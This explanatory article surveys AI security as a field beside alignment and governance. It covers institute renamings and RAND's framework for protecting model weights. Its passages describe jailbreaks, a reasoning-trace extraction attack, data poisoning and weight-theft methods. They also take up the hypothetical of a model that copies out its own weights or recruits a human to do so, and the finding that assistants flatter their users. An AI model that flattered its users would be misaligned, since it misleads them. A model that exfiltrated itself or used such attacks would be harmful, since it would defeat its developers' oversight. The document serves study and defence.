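# AI security as a research stream alongside alignment and governance

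## What the three streams are

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to help design a virus or an AI system escaping its developer's control. People in the field commonly sort their work into three streams. Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. AI security is research and engineering that protects AI systems from deliberate attack, and protects everyone else from attacks by people using AI or by AI systems themselves. AI governance deals with the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer AI development and use.

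Much of this work concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, describes weights as the strengths of the connections inside a neural network. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and they largely determine how the model answers. Weights are stored as files, so a thief can copy them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring and terms of use.

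A common way into the field is a fellowship, a fixed-term research placement with funding and a mentor. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, is offering its winter 2027 fellows a twelve-week placement with a stipend of $6,400 a month, a computing budget, and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller research groups.

### The work and the people who do it

Alignment researchers study why training produces behaviour that nobody wanted, and how to detect and correct it. One example is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave five leading AI assistants four kinds of writing task, and all five were consistently sycophantic. They also found that the people whose judgements are used to train such assistants were more likely to prefer an answer that matched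 the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The fault lay at least partly in what the training rewarded, and no attacker was involved.

People who do this work are employed by frontier developers, research organisations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute and university groups. They mostly publish their research. OpenAI, for example, expects its fellows to produce papers, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) or datasets, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026).

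Security work starts from an adversary. Its basic tool is the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A teenager with a chat window and an intelligence service with a spy on the developer's staff call for different defences, and a defence is hard to judge without knowing which attacker it is meant to stop. Some people also use the term more loosely. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, teaches a unit called "Threat Models" that covers routes to disaster in general, including ones with no human attacker.

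80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact work, divides the stream into three jobs in its career guide *AI security*: keeping outside attackers away from AI systems, stopping AI systems that themselves behave like attackers, and checking that companies and governments obey any rules they have agreed to. Abbey Chaver, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives a similar list in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, based on what Chaver calls a "relatively shallow investigation". That list covers the confidentiality and integrity of models, controls on who may use dangerous abilities, verification of how computing power is being used, and methods for getting work safely out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

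A recent attack, which MATS also features, is an example of this work. Commercial providers hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers by sending it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that a block from one model also worked in other people's sessions and with the same provider's other models. They therefore gave a strong model's block to a weaker, less guarded model and got it to write out the contents. From 315,320 blocks that developers had left in public code repositories, they recovered 182 passwords or other credentials. They told the providers and proposed fixes.

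MATS's *Systems Security*, which describes its programme for people who protect data centres, chips and model weights, lists audits, technical specifications, prototype defences, attack demonstrations and proposals for verification as typical output. The customers for this work are developers' security teams, hardware makers and officials who need enforceable rules. Employers include the frontier developers, think tanks such as RAND, government institutes and start-ups. 80,000 Hours says that most of the work still resembles ordinary information security, the established profession of protecting computers, networks and data.

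Governance researchers ask which rules AI needs, who should make them and how to enforce them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is one of the older groups. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* credits the group's 2018 research agenda with helping to define the field, and lists risk analysis, the economics of AI, US-China relations and forecasts of AI progress among its subjects. Former fellows have gone to governments in the US, the UK and the EU, AI companies, think tanks and universities, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*. They write reports, journal articles and advice to officials, and some go on to draft the rules.

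### One model, seen from each stream

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new AI models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. One of these companies was Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the first model under a stricter set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) documents the case at length and describes the protections.

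For alignment researchers, the question is whether the model will refuse. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its earlier models, under the more basic Level 2, were already trained to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In such requests the user's and developer's intentions conflict, because the user wants the recipe and the developer does not want the model to give it. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be the developer's, the user's or society's, depending on the context. Here the developer's and society's wishes have to take priority over the user's. The model should also keep helping the vaccine researcher whose questions look much the same. A model that refuses in testing may not refuse in real use, since models have become better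 at telling the two apart.

Security researchers take the refusal as given and ask how somebody could get round it. One way is to trick the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone designs to get past a model's safeguards, for instance by dressing the request up as something harmless. The other way is to steal the weights. A thief who has them needs no clever prompts, because further training can strip the refusals out. The version of Anthropic's scaling policy that applied in 2025 sets a test for each danger. Before release, Anthropic checks whether its safeguards stand up to persistent attempts at misuse, and whether the weights are "highly protected against non-state attackers". The second phrase is a small threat model. It covers criminals and terrorists, and it promises nothing about the intelligence service of a large country. (Not everyone files jailbreaks under security; MATS,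 for one, leaves them out of its systems security programme.)

Governance researchers ask who may train such a model, who tests it and who decides on its release. Anthropic made most of these decisions itself. It wrote its own policy, ran the tests and has since revised the policy. Under the 2025 version, a model gets stricter treatment if it crosses a capability threshold or if the company cannot show that it is safely below one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of the policies are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of them into law.

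Governments can also step in directly. In April 2026, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its skill at finding security holes in software. Eight weeks later it released a public version, Fable, and within days the US government forced the company to take it offline, citing national security. The worry was hacking, not germs, but the question of who makes the final decision on a release is the same. 80,000 Hours also describes proposals for outside monitoring of every training run above a certain size. Rob Wiblin, one of its podcast hosts, argued in November 2026 for government auditors inside the companies and reported support in both US parties for a law that would make developers secure their models' weights. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarizes his argument.

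The three streams depend on one another, as in Wiblin's last item, which is a governance measure about security. MATS justifies its security programme on the grounds that success in alignment only matters in practice if nobody steals the weights or tampers with the machines. Security also needs alignment, because even a perfectly guarded model is unsafe if it explains how to culture anthrax. Both need governance, because developers in a hurry may skip them if no rule or policy obliges them to pay for either.

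### Where the three-part wording comes from

The division into alignment, security and governance is a working convention among the programmes that train people for the field and their funders, and has no single author.

An older, simpler scheme divided the field into technical work and governance. The Oxford student group OAISI still used it in early 2025, when its fellows spent three weeks on the basics and then chose a technical or a governance track. Information security was somewhat separate, a profession the field needed to borrow from. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, an 80,000 Hours review, treats technical safety research and information security as two neighbouring careers and advises governance people to get to know both.

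Security had already appeared beside the other two in early 2023, in a list by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes, gives four ways to reduce the risk from AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies that stay near the front, and strong security. Its table of jobs has separate rows for safety research, information security and government. The list looks like a forerunner of the three streams, although it includes careful companies as a fourth item and there is no evidence that later programmes took their wording from it.

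The record at MATS is easier to follow, because the programme has written a new description of itself for almost every intake. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started it in late 2021 to get more people working on alignment theory. For winter 2023–24, MATS offered mentorship only in AI alignment. In May 2024 it listed its fields as alignment, governance and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), but in September it listed only alignment. On 19 March 2025, MATS opened applications for a programme in "AI alignment, security, and governance", apparently the first time it had used those words. Twelve days later, MATS (2025) named the same three fields in a notice to a mathematics mailing list.

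The wording has mostly stayed the same since. MATS swapped the last two terms in autumn 2025 and added interpretability as a fourth for summer 2026. Its calls for autumn 2026 and winter 2027 returned to the March 2025 version. The wording still varied within the MATS home page in September 2026, which listed mentors in "alignment, transparency, and security" at the top and in "alignment, governance, and security" further down. MATS also admits people through more tracks than either phrase suggests.

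Black in AI Safety and Ethics, or BASE, went further by building the division into its fellowship. The organisation started in late 2025 to bring more Black researchers into the field. In a funding proposal that December, BASE planned four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of mentored research in one of "three BASE streams (AI Alignment, AI Governance, AI Security)". A mid-2026 call for BASE mentors on the Effective Altruism opportunities board listed the same three streams. MATS probably influenced this structure, since two of BASE's three founders had managed research there and a co-executive director of MATS sits on BASE's advisory board.

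Other organisations divide the field differently. Anthropic's fellows programme covers alignment, interpretability and AI security but not governance, as THE Journal reports. OpenAI (2026) lists robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse among the priorities of its Safety Fellowship, all under the heading of safety and alignment. Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow* reproduces a notice for the Pivotal fellowship's early 2026 intake, which names only two parts, "safety and governance". 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, from June 2026, gives technical safety research, AI security and AI policy separate entries in a list of more than twenty careers that also includes journalism and diplomacy.

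## How a problem is assigned to alignment, security or governance

Programmes that use the same names for the streams can still assign the same problem to different ones, as MATS does when it keeps jailbreaks out of systems security. People tend to sort problems by one of three rules, often without stating it: whether the harm is an accident or an attack, where the danger comes from, or who has the skills and the job to deal with it. On easy problems, all three rules lead to the same stream. Sycophancy is an accident, it arises in the model, and alignment researchers study it. A burglar who steals a hard drive full of model weights is an outside attacker, and stopping him is a security engineer's job. But the rules lead to different streams on several of the problems that worry the field most.

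### Accident or attack

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. An attack can breach confidentiality (a secret leaks), integrity (someone alters the system or its data) or availability (the system stops working). This definition of AI safety is narrower than the usual use of the term for the whole field because it leaves out deliberate harm, and it corresponds roughly to alignment plus ordinary reliability engineering.

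A checksum can detect accidental changes to a message, but not changes made by someone trying to fool the recipient. Suppose Alice writes to Bob over a noisy line. She runs the message through a public formula that produces a short number, the checksum, and sends it with the message. Bob applies the same formula to what he receives, and if noise has garbled the message, his number will almost certainly differ from hers. But if Eve intercepts the message, she can rewrite it and compute a new checksum with the same formula, and Bob's check will pass. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which depends on both the message and a secret key that only they hold. Without the key, Eve cannot produce the right code for her altered version.

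Lin and colleagues break a security problem into three parts: an asset, such as the weights, the training data, the computers or the job the system does; an adversary who means harm; and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A hospital model that misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image has a weakness but no adversary, so this is a safety problem. If somebody tampered with the training data to skew the diagnoses, it is a security problem, even though the patient gets the same wrong answer.

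Accidents and attacks call for different tests, which is one reason to distinguish them even when the harm is the same. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accidents are fairly stable once identified. A developer can collect a large sample of the requests people make, train the model to do well on them on average, and estimate how often it will fail. An attacker does not pick requests at random. If ordinary use triggers a fault once in a million times, an attacker who controls the conditions can trigger it every time. The developer therefore has to minimise the largest loss an opponent could cause (a minimax problem), and the average loss is a poor guide to that. This is also why security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single attack beats it, though the same defence may still be well worth having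 against accidents.

The rule is hard to apply because intent is hard to see. Qi and colleagues concede a grey area in which ordinary users type hostile things into a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, and they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved in 2016. The rule also covers only accidents and attacks, so it cannot assign a problem such as a missing law to governance.

### Where the danger comes from

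Sorting problems by the source of the danger covers all three streams and does not require guessing at motives. A problem goes to alignment if the danger arises in the model, to security if it comes from an outsider, and to governance if it comes from an institution, such as a company that cuts corners or a government that has no means of checking.

Problems are hard to assign because harm usually has several causes in a row. Lin and colleagues describe how an attack can lead to dangerous behaviour, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, and how a flaw can enable an attack, as when propagandists exploit a model's known bias. Fixing the flaw may then create a new opening for attackers. Whoever assigns the problem has to decide which cause counts as the source, and people tend to choose the one they know how to fix.

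### Who does the work

Assigning problems by skills and employers is the least principled of the three rules, and probably the most influential in day-to-day work. According to Qi and colleagues, safety work deals more directly with the eventual damage to society and often needs social as well as technical knowledge, while security work needs people who are used to thinking like an attacker. Funders have divided the work in a similar way. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded under a different programme. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises people working on AI safety to learn from transport and healthcare, and people working on AI security to start from its cybersecurity framework.

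Each group then writes mostly for its own members. Qi and colleagues searched one large technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses referred to attacks on AI.

A problem that falls between two professions can end up with no one working on it. US medical device makers already worked under a risk management framework for safety when the Food and Drug Administration decided in 2014 that it had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress required them to address cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that a safety regime does not automatically cover security. It is a fairly good precedent, since a pacemaker with a radio link has much in common with an AI system that takes instructions over the internet.

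### Five hard cases

The table applies the three rules to five problems. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Problem | Accident or attack? | Where does the danger come from? | Who does the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Security | Security (a user), or alignment if the fault lies in the model for giving in | Both: alignment staff train the refusals and security testers attack them |
| A poisoned training set | Security if someone planted the data, alignment if not | Security (whoever supplied the data) | Both: machine-learning researchers and security staff |
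| A model that copies its own weights out | Alignment, unless the model counts as an attacker | Alignment (the model) | Largely security staff, who guard the network |
| A paying customer's misuse | Security, although the customer breaks into nothing | Security (a user) | Largely alignment and policy staff, who train refusals and write terms of use |
| A chip that reports how it is used | No answer | Governance (a company or state that may break a rule) | Security (chip designers and cryptographers) |

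Researchers disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security failure when the model's output is harmless. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb recipes jailbroken models give are too naive and impractical to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues answer that developers intend their systems to have guardrails, so an attacker who breaks one has caused a security failure even if the recipe is useless. They add that researchers should learn to defend guardrails before the recipes improve. Events since 2024 have favoured their answer, including developers' decision in 2025 to add safeguards against biological weapons.

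The choice of label can also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues describe two cases under US law, though they caution that liability for AI is unclear. If a company installs no guardrails and its model injures someone, a court could hold the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails with an attack, the court may find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the injury. The company can also argue that the industry has no settled way of stopping such attacks. Developers therefore have a financial reason to describe a failure as an attack.

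A poisoned training set contains bad examples that teach the model errors or hidden behaviour. The intent rule is hard to apply because the developer may never learn whether a saboteur or a careless contractor wrote a bad file, and the rule assigns those cases to different streams even if the files are identical. The developer has to find and remove the file either way, so for this problem the rule seems to matter more for the investigation afterwards than for the repair.

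Whether a model that copies out its own weights is a security problem depends largely on whether software can be an adversary. The adversaries Lin and colleagues list are all people: hackers, criminal organisations, agents of a state and malicious insiders. They class an AI system that pursues the wrong objective as a safety failure, however purposeful it looks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes misalignment as the case where "the AI is an adversary". Its approach is first to try to train the model well and then, in case the training has failed, to treat the model as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access control from computer security. It also considers a model that recruits a human criminal to help it get the weights out, and recommends defences against both. That advice is sensible, and engineers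 need the network controls however the problem is classified.

A customer who pays for an account and asks the model for help with a fraud doesn't fit the scheme of asset, adversary and vulnerability. The model is working as the company built it, so there is no vulnerability unless its helpfulness counts as one. Lin and colleagues' summary for chatbots puts avoiding harmful instructions under safety and stopping people from deliberately generating malicious code under security, so a request for malware fits both.

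Alignment research may make this case worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but argue that an AI system that reliably serves its users will also serve malicious ones. They think many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. For the remaining risk, they look to robustness, methods of controlling AI systems that nobody fully trusts, and above all good governance. The strength of their argument about misuse depends on whose intentions a model follows. If the model puts the developer's wishes above the user's, refusing to help a fraudster is part of alignment, and the concern becomes developers and governments with bad aims.

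The reporting chip is an unusual entry because it is a remedy rather than a problem. Some proposals for enforcing AI rules rely on chips that can show an inspector how a company has used them. The intent rule, which separates accidents from attacks, doesn't apply until somebody tampers with the chip. The chip is a governance measure because it guards against an organisation breaking its word. But building one that resists tampering by its owner requires hardware security engineers, and a governance programme without them can write the rule but will have no way to check compliance.

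### Other ways to divide the field

Several authors have drawn the lines elsewhere, usually because they had a different use in mind.

Qi and colleagues define safety work as protecting the outside world from the AI system, and security work as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The paying customer's fraud is deliberate, so the distinction between accidents and attacks would make it a security matter. Under Qi and colleagues' definitions it is a safety matter, because it harms the outside world and leaves the system intact.

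Their main demand is that anyone who manages AI risk should explicitly cover both safety and security. Otherwise, they argue, academics campaign for "AI safety" rules, using the term to include attacks without saying so, and officials who have worked on nuclear power or aviation, where the two words mean different things, write rules that leave attacks out. Translation adds to the confusion, because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both. The distinction mattered in nuclear diplomacy, where the US often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because the latter could expose weak points in its own installations. AI negotiators may face the same problem, and keeping the two separate at least lets them see what they are offering to share.

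The DeepMind scheme sorts risks into four areas by the kind of defence that helps. In misuse, the user is the adversary, so the developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of reach by guarding the weights, restricting access and watching for abuse. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system. Mistakes have no adversary, and ordinary testing and cautious roll-out should deal with most of them. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

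Shah and colleagues say their scheme is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave things out. It makes an engineer's next step easier to see but is less useful to anyone else. They set mistakes aside because severe harm from them is much less likely, and structural risks because a developer is badly placed to fix them, which often takes new norms or institutions. Much of governance is therefore outside the scheme, although they call technical solutions only half of the picture.

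*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) instead places security inside governance. This grouping makes it easy to see the reporting chip as a technical tool needed to enforce a rule, but it obscures the security work that a developer would want to do even without rules, to keep a competitor from stealing its product.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts harms into three groups rather than sorting the work of addressing them. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy, where harm can build up with no attacker and no faulty model. The scheme is best at showing systemic risks, which no single stream covers in full. The theft of model weights has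 no heading of its own, presumably because a theft harms the public only through what the thief does next. Officials who read only the list of risks could easily underrate the work of guarding the weights.

### How far "AI security" stretches

According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts agree that AI security involves protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning, whereas "AI safety" can mean anything from a car stopping at red lights to preventing deepfakes. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned Axios against rigid definitions that put bias and harmful content in separate categories.

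Some people in the field want the term to cover a good deal more than the core. Lahav and Nevo, in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, propose to treat AI security as everything in which AI and security meet. Dan Lahav was speaking for Pattern Labs, a security company, and Sella Nevo for RAND. Lahav promised four parts and, short of time, named three:

- Security for AI protects weights and other critical components, and includes information security that keeps an AI system contained.
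- AI for security covers the use of AI in attack and in defence. Lahav stressed that the field runs in both directions, since AI is something to defend and also "part of the solution or the problem".
- Foundational work means strategy for the field, advocacy, funding and the recruitment of talent.

Lahav said the definition was meant as a "broad tent" for a field so young that a Wikipedia search for it led to airport security. It works well for recruiting, because a hardware engineer, a malware specialist and a grantmaker can all find a place in it. It is less strict as a rule for sorting work into streams. Under its third part, lobbying for better protection of model weights counts as security work, while most other rules would count it as governance. Anyone comparing the sizes of the streams has to know whether the count used this broad definition or only its core.

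Cisco, a large supplier of networking and security products, published its own definitions in December 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as "the discipline of ensuring AI accountability" together with protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. These protections come from traditional cybersecurity. Cisco adds accountability because companies now give their employees' permissions to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own with little supervision, and somebody has to be able to audit and control what the agents do. Cisco defines AI safety as helping AI systems to behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

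Chang and colleagues put security and safety into a single catalogue. One half lists 19 goals an attacker might have, with 40 techniques and 112 variants of those techniques. The other half lists 25 categories of harmful content. They combine the two because attackers do, for example by using hostile instructions to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time. The framework is for companies that buy and run AI systems, so "safety" here is closer to keeping a customer service bot polite and fair than to preventing a catastrophe. A job advertised as "AI safety" at such a company may therefore have little to do with the field described here. The accountability clause, however, brings into security the question of whether an agent does what the person behind it wanted, which alignment researchers also regard as theirs.

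### The renamed institutes

Governments have had to choose among these meanings when naming the public bodies that test AI models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security separately, as protecting AI systems from malicious attackers, and included both in the institute's scope. The institute planned tests in four areas: abilities that could help criminals and weapon makers, effects on society such as bias and damage to democracy, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

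On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute will focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announces a new criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and says that the institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

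In the institute's new name, "security" means national security and crime prevention, whereas in 2023 the institute defined AI security as protecting AI systems. Testing a model for its ability to help terrorists is a way to protect the public, so the scheme of Qi and colleagues would class it as safety work. The new name makes most sense as a statement about which harms the government ranks highest.

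Critics mostly objected to what the agency had dropped. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said that the narrower approach could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and expected that more of them would turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, instead feared that a body close to the defence ministry and in partnership with AI companies would give military AI systems superficial checks "under the banner of security" and then declare them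 fit for use.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* raises a further objection, that focusing only on misuse is like worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring the safety of the airplane. The center, a Washington group that wanted stronger AI rules, did not mind the new name as long as the work still covered faults in the systems themselves.

Kyle (2025) replied to some of this in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was still dealing with bias through a competition for fairer AI systems and its work on AI assurance. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore these risks.

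Later events support his second point. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", with no restriction to crime or national security. In the spring and summer of 2026 it published work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and a benchmark based on how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. The institute therefore still gives some attention to the AI systems themselves. Birtwistle's complaint has held up better, since the government had openly removed bias from the institute's focus.

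The Biden administration set up the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST in November 2023. In late May 2025 the plan was apparently to keep "safety" in the name, since Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that title, citing two people familiar with the matter. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his reason, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

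Lutnick complained that security had been used as a pretext, but the centre's new tasks were largely security tasks. It was to help industry write voluntary standards, test models for abilities relevant to cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign AI systems. Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break with the old institute, while MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's tasks support MacKenzie's view on dangerous capabilities. Voluntary standards and agreements with developers leave many of the decisions to the companies, but the centre's British counterpart is not a regulator either.

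At the end of May 2026, NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, an advisory group. The agency said the new name would "reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). In June, the House Science Committee (2026) considered a text that would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, bringing the American name close to the British one.

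A White House executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal meaning stayed the same, according to the text quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. By 12 October the US AI testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

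The more important changes in 2026 were to who runs the centre and what it publishes. CNA relays a report that three senior officials will answer to two White House officials, the science adviser and the national cyber director, because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lasted a few days in April, and the next resigned after some months. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Critics fear that the White House could soften the findings to suit the industry. Others argue that a centre closer to the president may get more attention and money.

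Some public work continues. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from an AI system. Such measurements are directly relevant to whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. CAISSI was responsible for that question when its name included the word "safety".

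## Protecting model weights and research secrets

Measurements of uplift help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs, but theft of the weights can undo most of those safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. Theft can also give people access to a model that the developer has chosen not to release. Anthropic held back Mythos, for example, but that decision would not have stopped someone who stole the weights from using it.

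A developer cannot recall a stolen model or correct its faults. RAND (2024) found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports about leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Using a stolen model costs very little compared with making one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that such a model can produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for under half a cent. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

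The harm from a theft depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can download. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. A stolen model also falls behind as newer ones come out, though an old model that can help people make a pathogen stays dangerous. The case for expensive protection is therefore strongest for the newest models, including unreleased ones.

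### How RAND rates attacks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the origin of the five-step scale on which security engineers and journalists now rate AI developers. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four co-authors interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists, security staff at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats (harm done by someone who already has legitimate access). They then listed the ways to steal a model's weights and arrived at 38, in nine categories:

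- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- going round the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy
- methods specific to AI
- tapping hard-to-reach data or networks
- physical break-ins
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring people

A method was listed if a real attack was known to have used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. The vast majority met the first criterion. Some of the examples are mundane. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer that had been fixed in an update more than two years earlier. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

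*Securing AI Model Weights* next sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and estimates the chance that one operation from each class would succeed with each method. The table gives the classes and two of the 38 methods: finding a flaw in the machine-learning software that runs the model, and bribing a staff member.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Flaw in the machine-learning software | Bribery | Level meant to stop this class |
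|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access | 60–80% | 60–80% | SL3 |
| OC4, routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, help from the state | 60–80% | 60–80% | SL4 |
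| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | SL5 |

These percentages assume a victim with the protection of an average technology company, roughly SL1, so they do not describe a developer that has invested in security. "Success" means the method brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a complete theft may take several such steps. Each figure is for a single operation, but leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

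RAND uses the scores to place each defence in the lowest level whose class of attacker has more than a 20% chance of using the method it counters. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3. Planting a spy among job applicants scores in the bottom band for the first three classes and 40–60% for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4. In RAND's table, nine of the 38 methods, including armed break-ins and reading secrets from the signals that equipment gives off, score in the bottom band for everyone except states. The report's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. A company that has only considered attacks by criminals may have no defence against any of these methods.

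The scores are rough. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed more about the weaker attackers than about states, whose best operations rarely become public. RAND expected the scores for AI-specific methods to change quickly. The attacker classes may be changing too. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from Anthropic that hackers working alone can now build attacks that used to require a state-sponsored group. If that is right, the budgets in the table overstate what an attack costs, and a company at SL2 faces more attackers than it planned for.

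### One bribe at five security levels

Suppose an outside group pays a researcher at a frontier developer to bring out the weights of its best model.

At SL1, a company has access controls, a log of who opened what, and encryption on a best-effort basis. A researcher with permission to use the weights can probably copy them to a drive, though the log might help identify the culprit later.

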